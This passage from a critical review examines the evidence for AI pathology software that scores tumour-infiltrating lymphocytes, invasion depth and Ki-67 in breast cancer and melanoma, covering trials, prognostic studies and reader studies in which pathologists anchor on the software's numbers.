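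A highly repeatable score can also be wrong. The researchers checked how the program classified cells against one pathologist's markings on five images. It correctly identified 60% of the immune cells, and 80% of the cells it labelled as immune were immune cells. At these rates, it would count about 75 immune cells for every 100 present. If the area score fell in proportion, a tumour with a true score of 12% would score 9%, below a 10% cut-off, and all 38 users would get roughly the same wrong result.

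The program did worst on a mixed category that included dying cells, red blood cells, granulocytes and staining faults, labelling only 9% correctly. It presumably counted some of the rest as tumour, stromal or immune cells, which would distort the score.

The survival results are a second reason not to rely on repeatability. The program calculated five TIL scores from the same detected cells, and all five were about equally repeatable, but only two were associated with survival in 111 patients from Yale. One of the other three was easTILs, the score designed to resemble a pathologist's. Patients above the median for easTILs died of melanoma at 0.91 times the rate of the remaining patients (95% interval 0.53 to 1.58).

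In the study by Aung and colleagues, the best software score and the pathologist's stromal score at a 10% cut-off performed almost identically. After adjustment for age, sex and stage, the ratio of death rates was 0.53 for the software and 0.54 for the pathologist. The paper concludes that only the software's score was independently linked to survival, but that result was only just statistically significant, and the pathologist's fell just short.

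### Marking the edge of an invasive tumour

Software that assesses invasion has to distinguish cancer that has grown into the surrounding tissue from carcinoma in situ and normal tissue. TIGER tested part of this task and found an average Dice score of 0.71 for invasive tumour. If the program's outline and the pathologist's enclose the same total area, this score means that the program missed 29% of the true tumour and that 29% of the area it marked was not invasive tumour.

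The pathologists had labelled carcinoma in situ, healthy glands and dead tissue separately, but the researchers merged these into a single "other" category before calculating the score. Mistaking carcinoma in situ for invasive cancer therefore lowered a program's score no more than mistaking fat for invasive cancer, although the first error is far more likely to mislead a doctor.

Triple-negative cancers, in which TIL scores matter most, may be particularly difficult to outline because their appearance varies so much. *Optimized tumour infiltrating lymphocyte assessment for triple negative breast cancer prognostics* used an existing program trained on more ordinary cancers. The program's outlines were unsatisfactory for some tumours, but the researchers had to accept them because tracing the cells by hand would have taken too long.

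A high Dice score does not guarantee an accurate measurement of the tumour. If a program outlined a round breast cancer 19.5 millimetres across half a millimetre too wide on every side, the Dice score would be 0.95, but the measured width would be 20.5 millimetres. Breast cancer staging separates two size categories at 20 millimetres, so the error would put the tumour in the wrong one. A study of invasion should therefore report the distance in millimetres between the program's outline and the pathologist's, as well as the overlap.

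Large areas dominate the Dice score, so small separate areas of cancer need their own count, which TIGER did not report. Pathologists had also selected the regions in advance, but a hospital needs to know whether a program would find a tiny focus anywhere on a whole slide, even far from the main tumour.

Such a test requires many examples. Even if a program found all 30 small foci in a study, the 95% interval for its miss rate would still extend to about one in nine. The study should also include slides without invasive cancer, because a program could find every focus by marking anything suspicious.

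### Depth of invasion

Depth matters especially in melanoma. Breslow thickness is the distance from the top of the granular layer, near the skin's surface, to the deepest invasive melanoma cell. If the tumour has formed an ulcer, the measurement starts at the ulcer's base. A melanoma without an ulcer that is thinner than 0.8 millimetres is T1a, the earliest invasive category. From 0.8 to 1 millimetre it is T1b, and doctors are more likely to consider removing a lymph node to check for spread. Thickness also affects how much skin the surgeon removes around the tumour.

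Pathologists agree fairly well on thickness. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images* cites a large international study in which community pathologists and experts had a kappa of 0.72 for thickness categories. This leaves some room for software to help, particularly near the boundaries between categories.

Depth is an unusual measurement because a single cell determines it. One misclassified nucleus among 1,000 changes a Ki-67 index by 0.1 percentage points, but one harmless cell mistaken for melanoma can add several tenths of a millimetre to a depth measurement if it lies deep enough. A program's accuracy across all cells is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on depth.

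*Towards Accurate Breslow Measurements* (Curti, Dall’Olio and colleagues, 2026) tested semi-automatic software on slides from 40 Bologna patients with thin melanomas. A user marks a rectangle that must contain the skin surface and all the cells to consider, and the software then helps measure the tumour's thickness. Seven pathologists measured the same tumours, one with a microscope and six by drawing a line on the digital image.

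The researchers were particularly interested in the angle of that line, which should be perpendicular to the skin surface, but the surface is often uneven. On a flat surface, a slanted line is too long by a factor of 1 ÷ cos(angle). If the line is 20 degrees off, a true thickness of 0.72 millimetres becomes 0.77. Pathologists normally round to one decimal place, so they would report 0.8, moving the tumour from T1a to T1b. An error of 5 degrees on a flat surface adds just 0.4%, which would change the stage only of tumours already at the boundary. Curti and colleagues suggest that even a few degrees could change the stage. The effect could be larger where the surface is folded, because a small change in angle can make the line end at a different height.

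The researchers found that the more the pathologists' chosen angles varied, the more their thickness measurements varied, which supports the idea that choosing the angle is a source of disagreement. The software's results differed significantly from those of five of the seven pathologists, and the researchers concluded that experts tend to overestimate thickness.

That conclusion assumes that the software was right. It may have been, since the geometry gives good reason to expect slanted lines to be too long, but the study did not independently measure the true depth. A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. Hospitals need to know the typical error in millimetres and how many patients would change category.

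The study left out two harder problems. A colleague gave five of the pathologists the position of the deepest cell, so their measurements show the effect of choosing a line but not of finding the cell. All 40 tumours were in the thinnest category by the original measurement, so the study could reveal whether software makes thin melanomas look thicker, but not whether it makes thicker ones look thin, which is the more dangerous mistake. Curti and colleagues themselves wrote in June 2026 that no validated tool of this kind was yet established for routine use.

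### The depth-of-invasion claim for RuiPath 2.0

Two months later, Ruijin Hospital and Huawei Cloud launched RuiPath 2.0, claiming that it gives "precise, interpretable annotations" of features including depth of invasion. The launch report from Internet Info Agency says the model covers 19 types of cancer and 205 diagnostic tasks, detects lymphoma with 96.48% accuracy, and had the best known results on 42 of 59 tasks. The report does not give an error for depth or identify depth as one of the 42.

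Results from a hospital that used an earlier version concern different tasks. According to 千龙网's *首批二十余家医院接入云上RuiPath病理大模型，瑞金医院联合华为云加速医疗AI普惠* (2026), a Chinese news report from June, Handan Central Hospital adapted the model to its own breast cancer slides. The model's accuracy in detecting tumour on a slide rose from about 95% to nearly 100%, and its accuracy in identifying the type of tumour exceeded 90%. On small bowel biopsies, the figures were 99% and more than 93%.

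These figures are encouraging for tumour detection, but they do not support the claim about depth, because a program could recognise cancer on every slide and still misjudge how far it has grown. The bowel biopsies could not show whether that claim is true, because staging bowel cancer depends on which layer of the bowel wall the tumour has reached, and a small biopsy usually contains only the innermost layers.

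Researchers could test this claim by running a locked version of RuiPath 2.0 on surgical specimens from hospitals that had not supplied training data, and comparing its depth measurements with those of several pathologists. They would need to report errors in millimetres for melanoma and the number of wrong layers for bowel cancer, with separate counts of tumours judged too deep and too shallow. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own slides, so a good result for the original model would not automatically apply to each hospital's version. More than 90 hospitals were using RuiPath by the end of August, according to 雷峰网's *瑞金医院联合华为云发布瑞智病理大模型RuiPath 2.0*.

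### Which errors could change treatment

Under the international guidelines for TIL scoring, the score includes lymphocytes and antibody-producing plasma cells but not granulocytes, another kind of immune cell. It also excludes dead or crushed tissue, scar-like (hyalinised) stroma, normal breast lobules and the surroundings of carcinoma in situ. Li and colleagues write that programs still need to learn to handle several of these components.

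The table applies some typical mistakes to the tumour described earlier, whose correct score is 10%. The sizes of the mistakes are invented.

| Mistake | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| The program misses plasma cells, which make up a fifth of the immune cells | 8% |
| It treats 2 square millimetres of dead tissue as stroma | 7.5% |
| It counts granulocytes that cover 0.1 square millimetres | 12% |
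| It includes 1 square millimetre of inflamed stroma around carcinoma in situ, 40% of it covered by immune cells | 14% |
| It mistakes crushed tumour cells that cover 0.3 square millimetres for lymphocytes | 14% |

The program counts crushed tumour cells as immune cells, which raises the score. It also fails to subtract them from the region, which enlarges the area treated as stroma but lowers the score only slightly. Dead tissue could raise or lower the score, since it may contain fragments that resemble lymphocytes.

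At present such mistakes would seldom change treatment for breast cancer, because doctors rarely base treatment on the TIL score alone. If hospitals began to leave out chemotherapy for patients with high scores, mistakes that raise the score would be the dangerous ones, because a patient could miss treatment she needed. Crushed tumour cells and inflamed tissue around carcinoma in situ would then deserve the closest checks. A score that was too low would more often lead to avoidable chemotherapy.

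Errors about invasion can already affect treatment. If a program labels carcinoma in situ as invasive and the pathologist accepts this, the patient may have lymph nodes removed or receive drugs unnecessarily. If it misses a small invasive focus in what otherwise looks like carcinoma in situ, she may miss treatment she needs. Crushed tissue can cause these errors too, because distortion can hide the edge of a duct and make it hard to tell whether cancer cells have broken out.

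In melanoma, the consequences of an error in measuring depth depend on how close the tumour's thickness is to a cut-off that guides treatment. Overestimating a 0.4 mm tumour by 0.1 mm changes little, but the same error on a 0.7 mm tumour could lead to a lymph node operation. Underestimating a 0.8 mm tumour by 0.1 mm could mean that the patient is not offered one.

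## Whether the scores predict what happens to patients

When software is judged against a pathologist's score, any disagreement counts against the software, even if the software is right. Patients' outcomes don't depend on either score, so researchers can use them to test which score better separates patients who relapse from those who remain well. Most such studies run the software on old slides from patients whose outcomes are already known.

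Studies usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event such as relapse in one group divided by the rate in another. For a continuous score, it compares patients whose scores differ by a fixed amount. If the hazard ratio is 0.85 for every 10 points on the TIL score, patients who score 40% relapse at 0.61 (0.85³) times the rate of otherwise similar patients who score 10%.

### Seven trials in triple-negative breast cancer

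CATALINA, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2026, is one of two studies led by Sherene Loi of the Peter MacCallum Cancer Centre in Melbourne. It pooled records from seven randomised trials of treatment after surgery for early triple-negative breast cancer. Of the 1,759 patients, 1,356 had complete clinical data, a pathologist's TIL score and AI scores. The ETOP IBCSG Partners Foundation, a Swiss-based trial organisation that contributed to the study, describes CATALINA as the first large independent validation of AI-based TIL scoring.

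The researchers used two existing programs that together produce five TIL scores. They ran both as locked models, so nobody could tune them to the trial data.

The AI scores agreed poorly with pathologists' scores. On 220 slides from an earlier study of agreement among pathologists, correlations between the AI scores and the pathologists' average ranged from 0.375 to 0.473. Even at the highest correlation, one score accounts for only 22% of the variation in the other. Errors by individual pathologists cannot explain much of the disagreement, because averaging had already reduced them.

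The AI scores nevertheless predicted outcomes. The table gives hazard ratios for higher scores, with 95% intervals, adjusted for other features of the patient and tumour. The AI column shows one of the five scores, the percentage of lymphocytes.

| Event | Pathologist's stromal TIL score | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer or death | 0.73 (0.66–0.82) | 0.80 (0.73–0.89) |
| Distant spread or death | 0.70 (0.61–0.79) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
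| Death from any cause | 0.72 (0.63–0.82) | 0.79 (0.70–0.88) |

The pathologists' score was more strongly associated with all three outcomes, but the intervals overlap and the two scores are on different scales. A better test is whether the AI score improves predictions that already use the pathologists' score. Adding either score to a model based on clinical features alone improved five-year predictions, but adding the AI score to a model that already included the pathologists' score did not improve them significantly further.

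The programs therefore measured something relevant to patients, but the pathologists had already captured most of it. A study of this size could have missed a small extra contribution from the programs. The centre's news release slightly overstated the result by calling AI models "just as good as a human pathologist" at this task.

### Three ways to score HER2-positive cancers

The second study used slides from APHINITY, a randomised trial in early HER2-positive breast cancer. After surgery, every participant received chemotherapy and trastuzumab, a drug that targets HER2. Half also received pertuzumab, a second drug with the same target, and the rest received a placebo.

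At a conference in December 2025, Salgado, Lara Gonzalez and colleagues presented TIL scores for 4,306 of the 4,804 participants. They scored the slides by eye, with conventional image analysis (the "digital" method) and with AI. The final publication covers 4,262 images, according to EMJ's *AI Lymphocyte Scoring Refines Breast Cancer Prognosis*.

Five pathologists who scored 262 of the cases agreed well, with an ICC of 0.84. The three methods agreed much less well with one another, as the Dutch medical site oncologie.nu reported from the conference:

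| Methods compared | ICC | Patients in the same group when split at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and digital | 0.48 | 82.7% |
| Manual and AI | 0.37 | 81.7% |
| Digital and AI | 0.62 | 83.1% |

The last column looks better partly because each method had its own cut-off, which removes differences in scale, and partly because some agreement occurs by chance. If each method puts a quarter of patients in the high group, two unrelated methods would agree on 62.5% of all patients. With the same split, 81.7% agreement means that the AI would place only about 63% of the pathologist's high-group patients in its own high group.

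Patients with higher scores still had fewer relapses under all three methods. The AI also measured immune hot spots, areas crowded with lymphocytes, which added information to each of the TIL scores. Among patients given pertuzumab, 97.2% of those with a high manual score and a high hot-spot score were alive and free of invasive disease after five years, compared with 89.6% of those with low scores on both. In another HER2-positive trial, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based spatial assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes (TIL) and outcome* also found that an AI measure of where the lymphocytes lie complemented manual scoring, especially when the manual score was low or intermediate.

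Two scores can disagree about many patients and still predict relapse equally well. Suppose a pathologist and a program each divide 1,000 patients into a high half and a low half:

| Group | Patients | Relapse within five years |
|---|---|---|
| High by both methods | 325 | 10% |
| High by the pathologist only | 175 | 20% |
| High by the program only | 175 | 20% |
| Low by both methods | 325 | 30% |

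Of the 500 patients the pathologist scores as high, 13.5% relapse, compared with 26.5% of those scored as low. The relapse rates are the same when the program does the scoring. Yet the two methods disagree about 350 patients, and kappa is only 0.30. Each score captures part of what matters about the immune response and adds errors of its own. A hospital that switched methods would keep the same prognostic accuracy on average, but about a third of its patients would change groups.

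### A simpler program for scoring TILs

Most TIL programs are trained on thousands of cells and regions that pathologists have marked by hand. *Label-efficient computational tumour infiltrating lymphocyte assessment in breast cancer (ECTIL)* (Schirris, Voorthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained only on the TIL percentage that a pathologist gave each slide. A general-purpose pathology network first converts each tile of the image into a list of numbers. ECTIL learns from these numbers how to score each tile and how much to weight it in the slide's overall score.

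One version needed only 356 slides and ten minutes of training on an ordinary graphics card. By comparison, the TIGER training data contain about 30,000 marked immune cells and 300 outlined regions. A laboratory could therefore retrain such a program quickly and with few slides if its own slides looked different.

Schirris and colleagues tested the version with the most training data (1,964 slides) on young Dutch women with triple-negative cancer who had received no chemotherapy or other drug treatment. Its scores correlated with the pathologists' at 0.69. In 384 of the women, the hazard ratio for death was 0.85 for each 10-point increase in the program's score (95% interval 0.77 to 0.93) and 0.86 for the same increase in the pathologists' score (0.81 to 0.92).

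These hazard ratios are similar, but in the preprint, *ECTIL* (January 2025), the pathologist score separated patients by survival more than the program's score did. When Schirris and colleagues split the women at the median pathologist score, three-year survival was 94% in the high group and 80% in the low group. Splitting at the program's median gave 90% and 83%, half the difference. One likely reason the hazard ratios are still similar is that the program's scores covered a narrower range, so a 10-point step was a larger part of that range.

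The program also did worse on lobular cancers, whose small, separate cells can look like lymphocytes. Across several groups of patients, scores from the version trained on 356 slides had a correlation of 0.36 with pathologists' scores on lobular cancers and 0.58 on the most common type.

### Lymphocytes in luminal cancers

Lymphocytes are less clearly a good sign in luminal breast cancer, the most common type, which has hormone receptors but lacks high levels of HER2. Some earlier studies found no link with prognosis, and others found that patients with more lymphocytes did worse. Rasic, Pouplier and colleagues (2026) used Visiopharm's TIL software on slides from 2,298 Danish women diagnosed between 2000 and 2003 in *AI-assisted image analysis of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes as a prognostic marker*. The women had received hormone treatment but no chemotherapy, so chemotherapy could not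 have obscured the effect of the lymphocytes.

Visiopharm had developed the software on triple-negative cancers, so the researchers first adjusted its tumour detection with 41 Danish slides, which they left out of the analysis. The study is therefore weaker evidence than CATALINA of how the product would perform in a new hospital without adjustment.

After adjustment for other features, each additional lymphocyte per 0.01 square millimetres of stroma was associated with a 5% lower rate of distant recurrence (hazard ratio 0.95, interval 0.91 to 0.99). It was also associated with a 9% lower rate of death in the first five years, but with almost no difference after that. The middle half of the tumours had between 0.97 and 3.06 lymphocytes in that area. A tumour at the top of this range would have a rate of distant recurrence only about 10% lower than one at the bottom.

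Without the adjustment, there was no significant link with recurrence. Rasic and colleagues argue that aggressive tumours attract more lymphocytes, which hides the benefit. In support of this, 63.5% of grade 3 tumours had a lymphocyte density above the median, compared with 39.4% of grade 1 tumours. The explanation is plausible, but the result is fragile, because the researchers found no link with recurrence, even after adjustment, when they divided patients into high and low groups.

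### Why cut-offs do not transfer between methods

A cut-off applies only to the scoring method it was based on. Among the young Dutch women, every patient whose pathologist score was 75% or more was alive after three years, so a doctor might reasonably want to use that cut-off to identify women who could do without chemotherapy. ECTIL's highest score was about 70%, so applying the same cut-off to its scores would have identified no one.

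Schirris and colleagues attribute this ceiling mainly to large slides with small tumours. Each irrelevant tile gets little weight, but there are so many that together they can make up half the total weight. If those tiles score zero, a tumour that should score 90% gets 45%.

The software in the Danish study reported lymphocyte density rather than the percentage of stroma covered, with a median of 1.66 lymphocytes per 0.01 square millimetres. If each cell covers 40 square micrometres, that is about 0.7% of the stroma, and a tumour at the 75th percentile would reach only 1.2%. A cut-off of 10% would be meaningless on this scale. Rasic and colleagues report an ICC of 0.74 between the software and a pathologist, but they had first rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1. As they acknowledge, that ICC cannot show whether the original scores agree.

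Matching percentiles is a partial solution. If a quarter of patients score above the pathologist's cut-off, the hospital sets the software's cut-off so that a quarter score above that too. The high group stays the same size but does not contain all the same patients. In APHINITY, Salgado and colleagues found that pathologists placed 562 of 2,573 patients with cancer in the lymph nodes in the high group, and an AI score placed 625 there. They report that the AI identified 253 additional patients. If only the AI scored these patients high, then both methods scored 372 high and the pathologists alone scored 190 high, so replacing the pathologists with the AI would add 253 patients to the group and remove 190.

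Percentiles also depend on which patients a hospital treats. A safer approach is to choose the cut-off from outcomes in patients scored with the same software, then confirm it in other patients. Pathologists have no agreed cut-off either. *Advances and challenges in biomarker guided management of triple-negative breast cancer*, a review from July 2026, notes that researchers commonly call scores below 10% low and scores of 60% or more high, but nobody has established universally valid cut-offs for treatment.

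### Ki-67, survival and gene-expression tests

Evidence that automated Ki-67 scores predict survival is about ten years old. *Prognostic value of automated KI67 scoring in breast cancer* covers tissue microarrays from 8,088 patients in ten studies. During a median follow-up of 7.5 years, 1,401 of them died. Among patients whose tumours had oestrogen receptors, those in the top quarter of Ki-67 scores died of breast cancer at 1.96 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.31 to 2.93). Among patients whose tumours lacked these receptors, the ratio was 1.23, which could have been due to chance.

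In the 2,440 patients who also had scores from pathologists, the two methods predicted survival about equally well. The top quarter of automated scores began at a Ki-67 index of 12%, well below the 20% cut-off that many clinicians use. The automated scores came from small discs of tissue, so the 12% cut-off may not suit counts from a hot spot or a whole slide.

Because survival takes years to observe, some researchers compare Ki-67 scores with gene-expression tests instead. In *Guestimating Molecular Subtyping of Breast Cancer by Ki67*, the AI and the pathologists had nearly the same average score on 146 biopsies. The researchers also checked how well the AI's and the pathologists' scores separated the slower-growing luminal A tumours from luminal B. They counted a tumour as luminal B if its Ki-67 index was at least 20% or it had few progesterone receptors. Two commercial gene tests, Oncotype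 DX and EndoPredict, supplied the reference standard for the 134 tumours with a clear result.

| Source of the Ki-67 score | Luminal A correctly identified (of 86) | Luminal B correctly identified (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pathology report | 55 (64%) | 33 (69%) |
| Average of three pathologists | 51 (59%) | 38 (79%) |
| AI | 45 (52%) | 39 (81%) |

The paper reports a sensitivity of 52% for the AI and 59% for the three pathologists. These percentages match the tumour counts only if sensitivity means the share of slower-growing (luminal A) tumours correctly identified, so the 52% does not mean that the AI missed half of the faster-growing (luminal B) tumours. The AI's main error was to classify 41 luminal A tumours as luminal B, which could lead to unnecessary chemotherapy.

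Overall, the AI classified five fewer tumours correctly than the three pathologists did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pathologists also had the advantage of averaging three readings. All three methods misclassified roughly a third of the tumours, so better counting alone is unlikely to make Ki-67 a substitute for gene tests.

The reference standard was inconsistent because it relied on two different tests. Of the tumours with a clear result, Oncotype DX classified 22% as luminal B and EndoPredict classified 60%. The tests were used on different patients, which may explain part of the difference, but EndoPredict's final score also includes clinical information that a Ki-67 count cannot reproduce.

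The Ki67 Working Group advises against acting on an index between 5% and 30%, a rule based on pathologists' scores. In this study, the rule would leave 83 of the 146 patients without a usable result if pathologists scored the slides, and 114 if the AI did.

### Prognosis and treatment benefit

A score can predict relapse without showing which treatment will help. To test whether it also predicts benefit from a treatment, researchers need similar patients who did and did not receive that treatment, preferably assigned at random. They then check whether the treatment's effect differs between patients with high and low scores.

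APHINITY randomly assigned patients to pertuzumab or placebo, so its data could be used to test whether TIL scores predict benefit from the drug. Among patients in the top quarter of manual TIL scores, those given pertuzumab relapsed or died at 0.36 times the rate of those given placebo. Among the rest, the ratio was 0.84. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). High-scoring patients also benefited clearly when the digital method (ratio 0.48) or AI (0.46) was used to identify them.

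Suppose that 10% of high-scoring patients and 15% of the others would relapse without pertuzumab. With these hazard ratios, the drug would lower those rates to about 4% and 13%. The high-scoring patients would gain more, about 6 percentage points compared with 2, even though their prognosis was already better.

In triple-negative cancer, by contrast, researchers hope to use high TIL scores to give less treatment. MDedge summarised an analysis of 1,966 patients with early disease who had no chemotherapy, in which each 10-point increase in the TIL score was associated with a 12% lower death rate. This suggests that some patients do well without chemotherapy, but with no treated group for comparison, the data cannot show how much it would have helped them. A score that is too high might therefore lead doctors to withhold chemotherapy from a patient with triple-negative cancer, but to give a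 patient with the other disease an extra drug she does not need.

The evidence on immune hot spots is less clear. At the conference, Salgado and colleagues said that the AI's spatial measures did not predict benefit from pertuzumab. According to EMJ's account of the final paper, the hot-spot score added information to "prognostic and predictive models" that already included TILs. Both can be true, because a measure that predicts relapse can improve such a model without identifying who benefits from the drug.

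APHINITY's TIL analysis was also secondary, and the trial did not use TIL scores to decide who received pertuzumab. According to EMJ, the researchers want the scores independently validated before routine use, and further work on whether they are useful with current HER2 drugs.

### Trials that use TIL scores to guide treatment

No published trial appears to have used an AI score to assign treatment. The closest trials rely on pathologists' scoring rules. *Treatment for early-stage triple-negative breast cancer based on tumor lymphocyte infiltration levels* describes ETNA, a trial in France and Spain that plans to enrol 354 patients with small tumours and no cancer in the lymph nodes. Patients over 40 with a TIL score of at least 50%, and younger patients with at least 75%, have surveillance instead of chemotherapy. Those who score at least 30% but below their age group's threshold receive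 chemotherapy and pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug. A central team scores a digital slide under the international TIL guidelines, and the trial's registration mentions no AI score.

A Dutch study, *Optimizing treatment for low stage triple-negative breast cancer patients*, will follow about 490 patients, some of whom may go without chemotherapy because of a high TIL score. The study is observational, so each patient makes that decision with her doctor. Schirris and colleagues plan to include ECTIL in a phase III trial of reduced treatment, but have not said that they will use its score to decide who receives chemotherapy.

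Tundra Space's *Deployment and Clinical Evaluation of an AI-powered Digital Oncology Biomarker Tool* lists a British project whose full title says that the tool will "guide treatment" in triple-negative cancer, but the project is an observational study of 50 patients, planned to start in August 2026. Its registration also claims over 90% accuracy in predicting survival across seven earlier trials. That figure means little without the number of patients who survived, because if nine in ten did, predicting survival for everyone would be 90% accurate.

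The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asks for different evidence depending on how a hospital will use a program. According to *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers*, concordance studies are enough for programs that measure an established marker, the lowest-risk class. A new prognostic marker needs high-quality retrospective data, and a marker that predicts response to a new treatment needs prospective trials. ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* adds that these trials should ideally be randomised.

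TIL software is hard to classify under this scheme. It is meant to measure an established marker, but the programs in CATALINA agreed too poorly with pathologists for concordance to justify their use. The case for them depends on how well they predict outcomes, so it makes more sense to judge them as new prognostic markers.

### The case for use where pathologists are scarce

Loi, who led both Lancet Oncology studies, argues that AI could measure TILs "at enormous scale", including where expert pathologists are not readily available. According to the centre's news release, the studies include a recommendation for wider use, particularly in such places. Loi also says that pathologists' scoring is highly reproducible when they follow a standard method, and that combining it with AI may work best.

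CATALINA supports this argument. In a hospital where nobody has time to score TILs, the alternative to an AI score is no score, and adding the AI score to clinical features predicted outcomes better than clinical features alone. The study gives little reason to add the software for prognosis in a hospital that already has reliable manual scores.

The slides in CATALINA came from patients in clinical trials, but a hospital short of pathologists may have less consistent staining or no scanner. ECTIL would give a score even to an image of bare glass, so Schirris and colleagues say it needs a separate program to check image quality. They also say a pathologist and the treating doctor must interpret each result. Software could save pathologists from having to estimate TILs, but a hospital would still need them to diagnose the cancer and confirm that the program had scored the right tissue.

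## What happens when pathologists score with the software's help

A pathologist who checks a program's score may be influenced by it, so the score in the patient's record depends on how pathologists respond to the software as well as on its accuracy. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 study of prostate biopsies, tested a program on its own and states that it could not show how pathologists would "use, accept, modify, or reject" the program's markings.

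### Comparing the same readers with and without AI

In a reader study, the same people score the same slides twice, once with the software and once without it. Researchers compare each person's two sets of scores, so differences in skill between readers matter less. However, readers may remember slides from the first round or improve with practice. A washout period, usually a gap of several weeks between rounds, reduces the effect of memory. To offset the effect of practice, researchers randomly choose which readers start with the software.

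If every pathologist scores first without the software and then with it, any improvement from practice or teaching looks like a benefit of the software. HealthDay's *AI training improves accuracy of HER2 immunohistochemistry scoring* describes a course in which 105 pathologists scored 20 breast cancers for HER2. They took one exam, heard a lecture, took a second exam, discussed the results and then took a third exam with AI. Agreement with the reference scores averaged 76.3% in the first two exams and 89.6% in the third. The software probably helped, but the lecture and the discussion may have helped too.

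### Ninety pathologists and ten tissue cores

Dy, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large reader study of Ki-67 software, *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments*. Ninety self-identified pathologists scored ten small cores of breast cancer online, with and without a program called UV-Net. The researchers put the aided and unaided readings in random order, kept the two readings of each core apart and changed the orientation of the image, instead of using a washout period.

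For the reference standard, a trainee pathologist marked the tumour nuclei in every core by hand, about 2,100 per core, and a breast pathologist checked the work. The true indices ranged from 7% to 28%, where pathologists disagree most.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Bias | −2.7 points | +0.7 points |
| Limits of agreement with the reference | −15.6 to +10.2 points | −5.1 to +6.5 points |
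| ICC | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Fleiss' kappa at a 20% cut-off | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Median time per core, without the first question | 7.2 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The reference standard did not depend on the software, so these results are evidence of better accuracy as well as better agreement. One core had a true index of 23.7%. Without AI, 77% of readers scored it below 20%, compared with 3% with it.

The readers also followed the software when it was wrong. On a core with a true index of 27.8%, the software gave 33.9%. The readers' average was 19.6% without AI and 32.3% with it, so they moved 89% of the way to the software's figure. This brought their average closer to the true index, but also took it past 30%, the Ki67 Working Group's threshold for supporting chemotherapy.

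Dy and colleagues report an average error of 0.6 points for the software alone, but that figure is its bias, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The software's average absolute error across the ten cores is 1.5 points. The pathologists who used the software had an average absolute error of 2.1 points, so they would have done slightly better, on average, by copying its scores exactly.

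The researchers asked the readers to count 500 cells per core. Nobody can do that in seven seconds, so most readers must have estimated by eye. The study therefore shows that AI improves on quick estimates, but it doesn't show whether AI improves on careful counts.

The time saved was small. The software saved an average of 1.5 seconds per core, and the median saving was 11.9%, excluding the first question, which was slow because readers were still learning the system. For five of the ten cores, the average time was longer with AI. Dy and colleagues also cite a study of an AI-equipped microscope in which 30 pathologists took 23.8 seconds with AI and 11.6 without it, although their average error fell by half. None of these timings covers a whole case in a working laboratory.

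Only 14.4% of the readers were practising pathologists, and many were retired. The researchers could not verify anyone's profession. They also excluded 26 of the 116 people who finished, because each had been wrong by more than 20 points at least once, but they report similar trends with them included.

### The Bern study

In the study by Solass and colleagues, published in September 2026, two pathologists and three medical students scored 50 breast cancers unaided and then, four weeks later, with HALO Breast IHC AI. This commercial program outlined the tumour, coloured each nucleus as positive or negative and displayed a percentage. The readers could report a different score.

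| Ki-67 result | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, pathologists | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ICC, students | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Fleiss' kappa at a 15% cut-off, pathologists | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Fleiss' kappa at a 15% cut-off, students | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Tumours that both pathologists put in the same group | 79% | 100% |
| Tumours that all three students put in the same group | 50% | 94% |

Agreement on the other three proteins in the study also rose. For progesterone receptors, the students' kappa went from 0.17 to 0.81. The students, whose only pathology training was a two-hour session, had tended to put tumours in a higher Ki-67 group than the pathologists did. With AI, this difference almost disappeared.

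Everyone scored without the software first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the software from that of practice. Solass and colleagues reasonably argue that nobody was likely to remember 200 individual scores for four weeks, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular slides.

However, practice is unlikely to explain an ICC of 1.00. If the tumours' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the ICC rounds to 1.00 only when the random error in each pathologist's scores has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points or less. Counting error alone has a standard deviation of 1.8 points for 500 nuclei at an index of 20%. Two pathologists who counted separately would almost certainly have disagreed more than an ICC of 1.00 allows, so they must usually have reported the software's number or something very close to it.

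The study has no independent count to show whether the aided readers' Ki-67 scores were right. Its reference was the original clinical report, which two pathologists had signed and nobody re-examined for the study. At least one of the five aided readers accepted the software's Ki-67 group in every case, so in most of the 11 cases where the software differed from the report, the readers had probably sided with it against their colleagues. They may have been correct to do so, since the report could have been wrong.

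Solass and colleagues acknowledge that the readers may have anchored on the software's output, and they present their results as evidence of agreement rather than accuracy. Some of the researchers work for Indica Labs, which makes the software, and a company specialist trained the readers to use it.

### Better agreement can hide worse accuracy

Pathologists who copy the same score from a program agree perfectly, even if the score is wrong. In this invented example, two pathologists score five tumours alone and then with a program that scores 7 points too high. When they use the program, both report its score.

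| Tumour | True index | Pathologist 1, unaided | Pathologist 2, unaided | Both, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 14% | 16% | 13% | 21% |
| C | 17% | 15% | 21% | 24% |
| D | 24% | 27% | 21% | 31% |
| E | 32% | 30% | 35% | 39% |

With AI, the ICC for absolute agreement rises from 0.87 to 1.00, but the average error also rises, from 2.4 points to 7. At a 20% cut-off, the unaided pathologists disagree about tumour C because one of them puts it in the wrong group. With AI they agree about every tumour, but both put B and C in the wrong group. The program would therefore look successful in a study that reported only agreement.

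Even a simple visual aid can improve agreement. Li, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of Ki-67 expression and repeatability in breast cancer*, gave pathologists a reference card covering indices from 5% to 90%. The card gave them a common scale but did not measure anything on the slides. Three of the pathologists scored 150 cancers with the card and with AI, and their agreement was very good with both.

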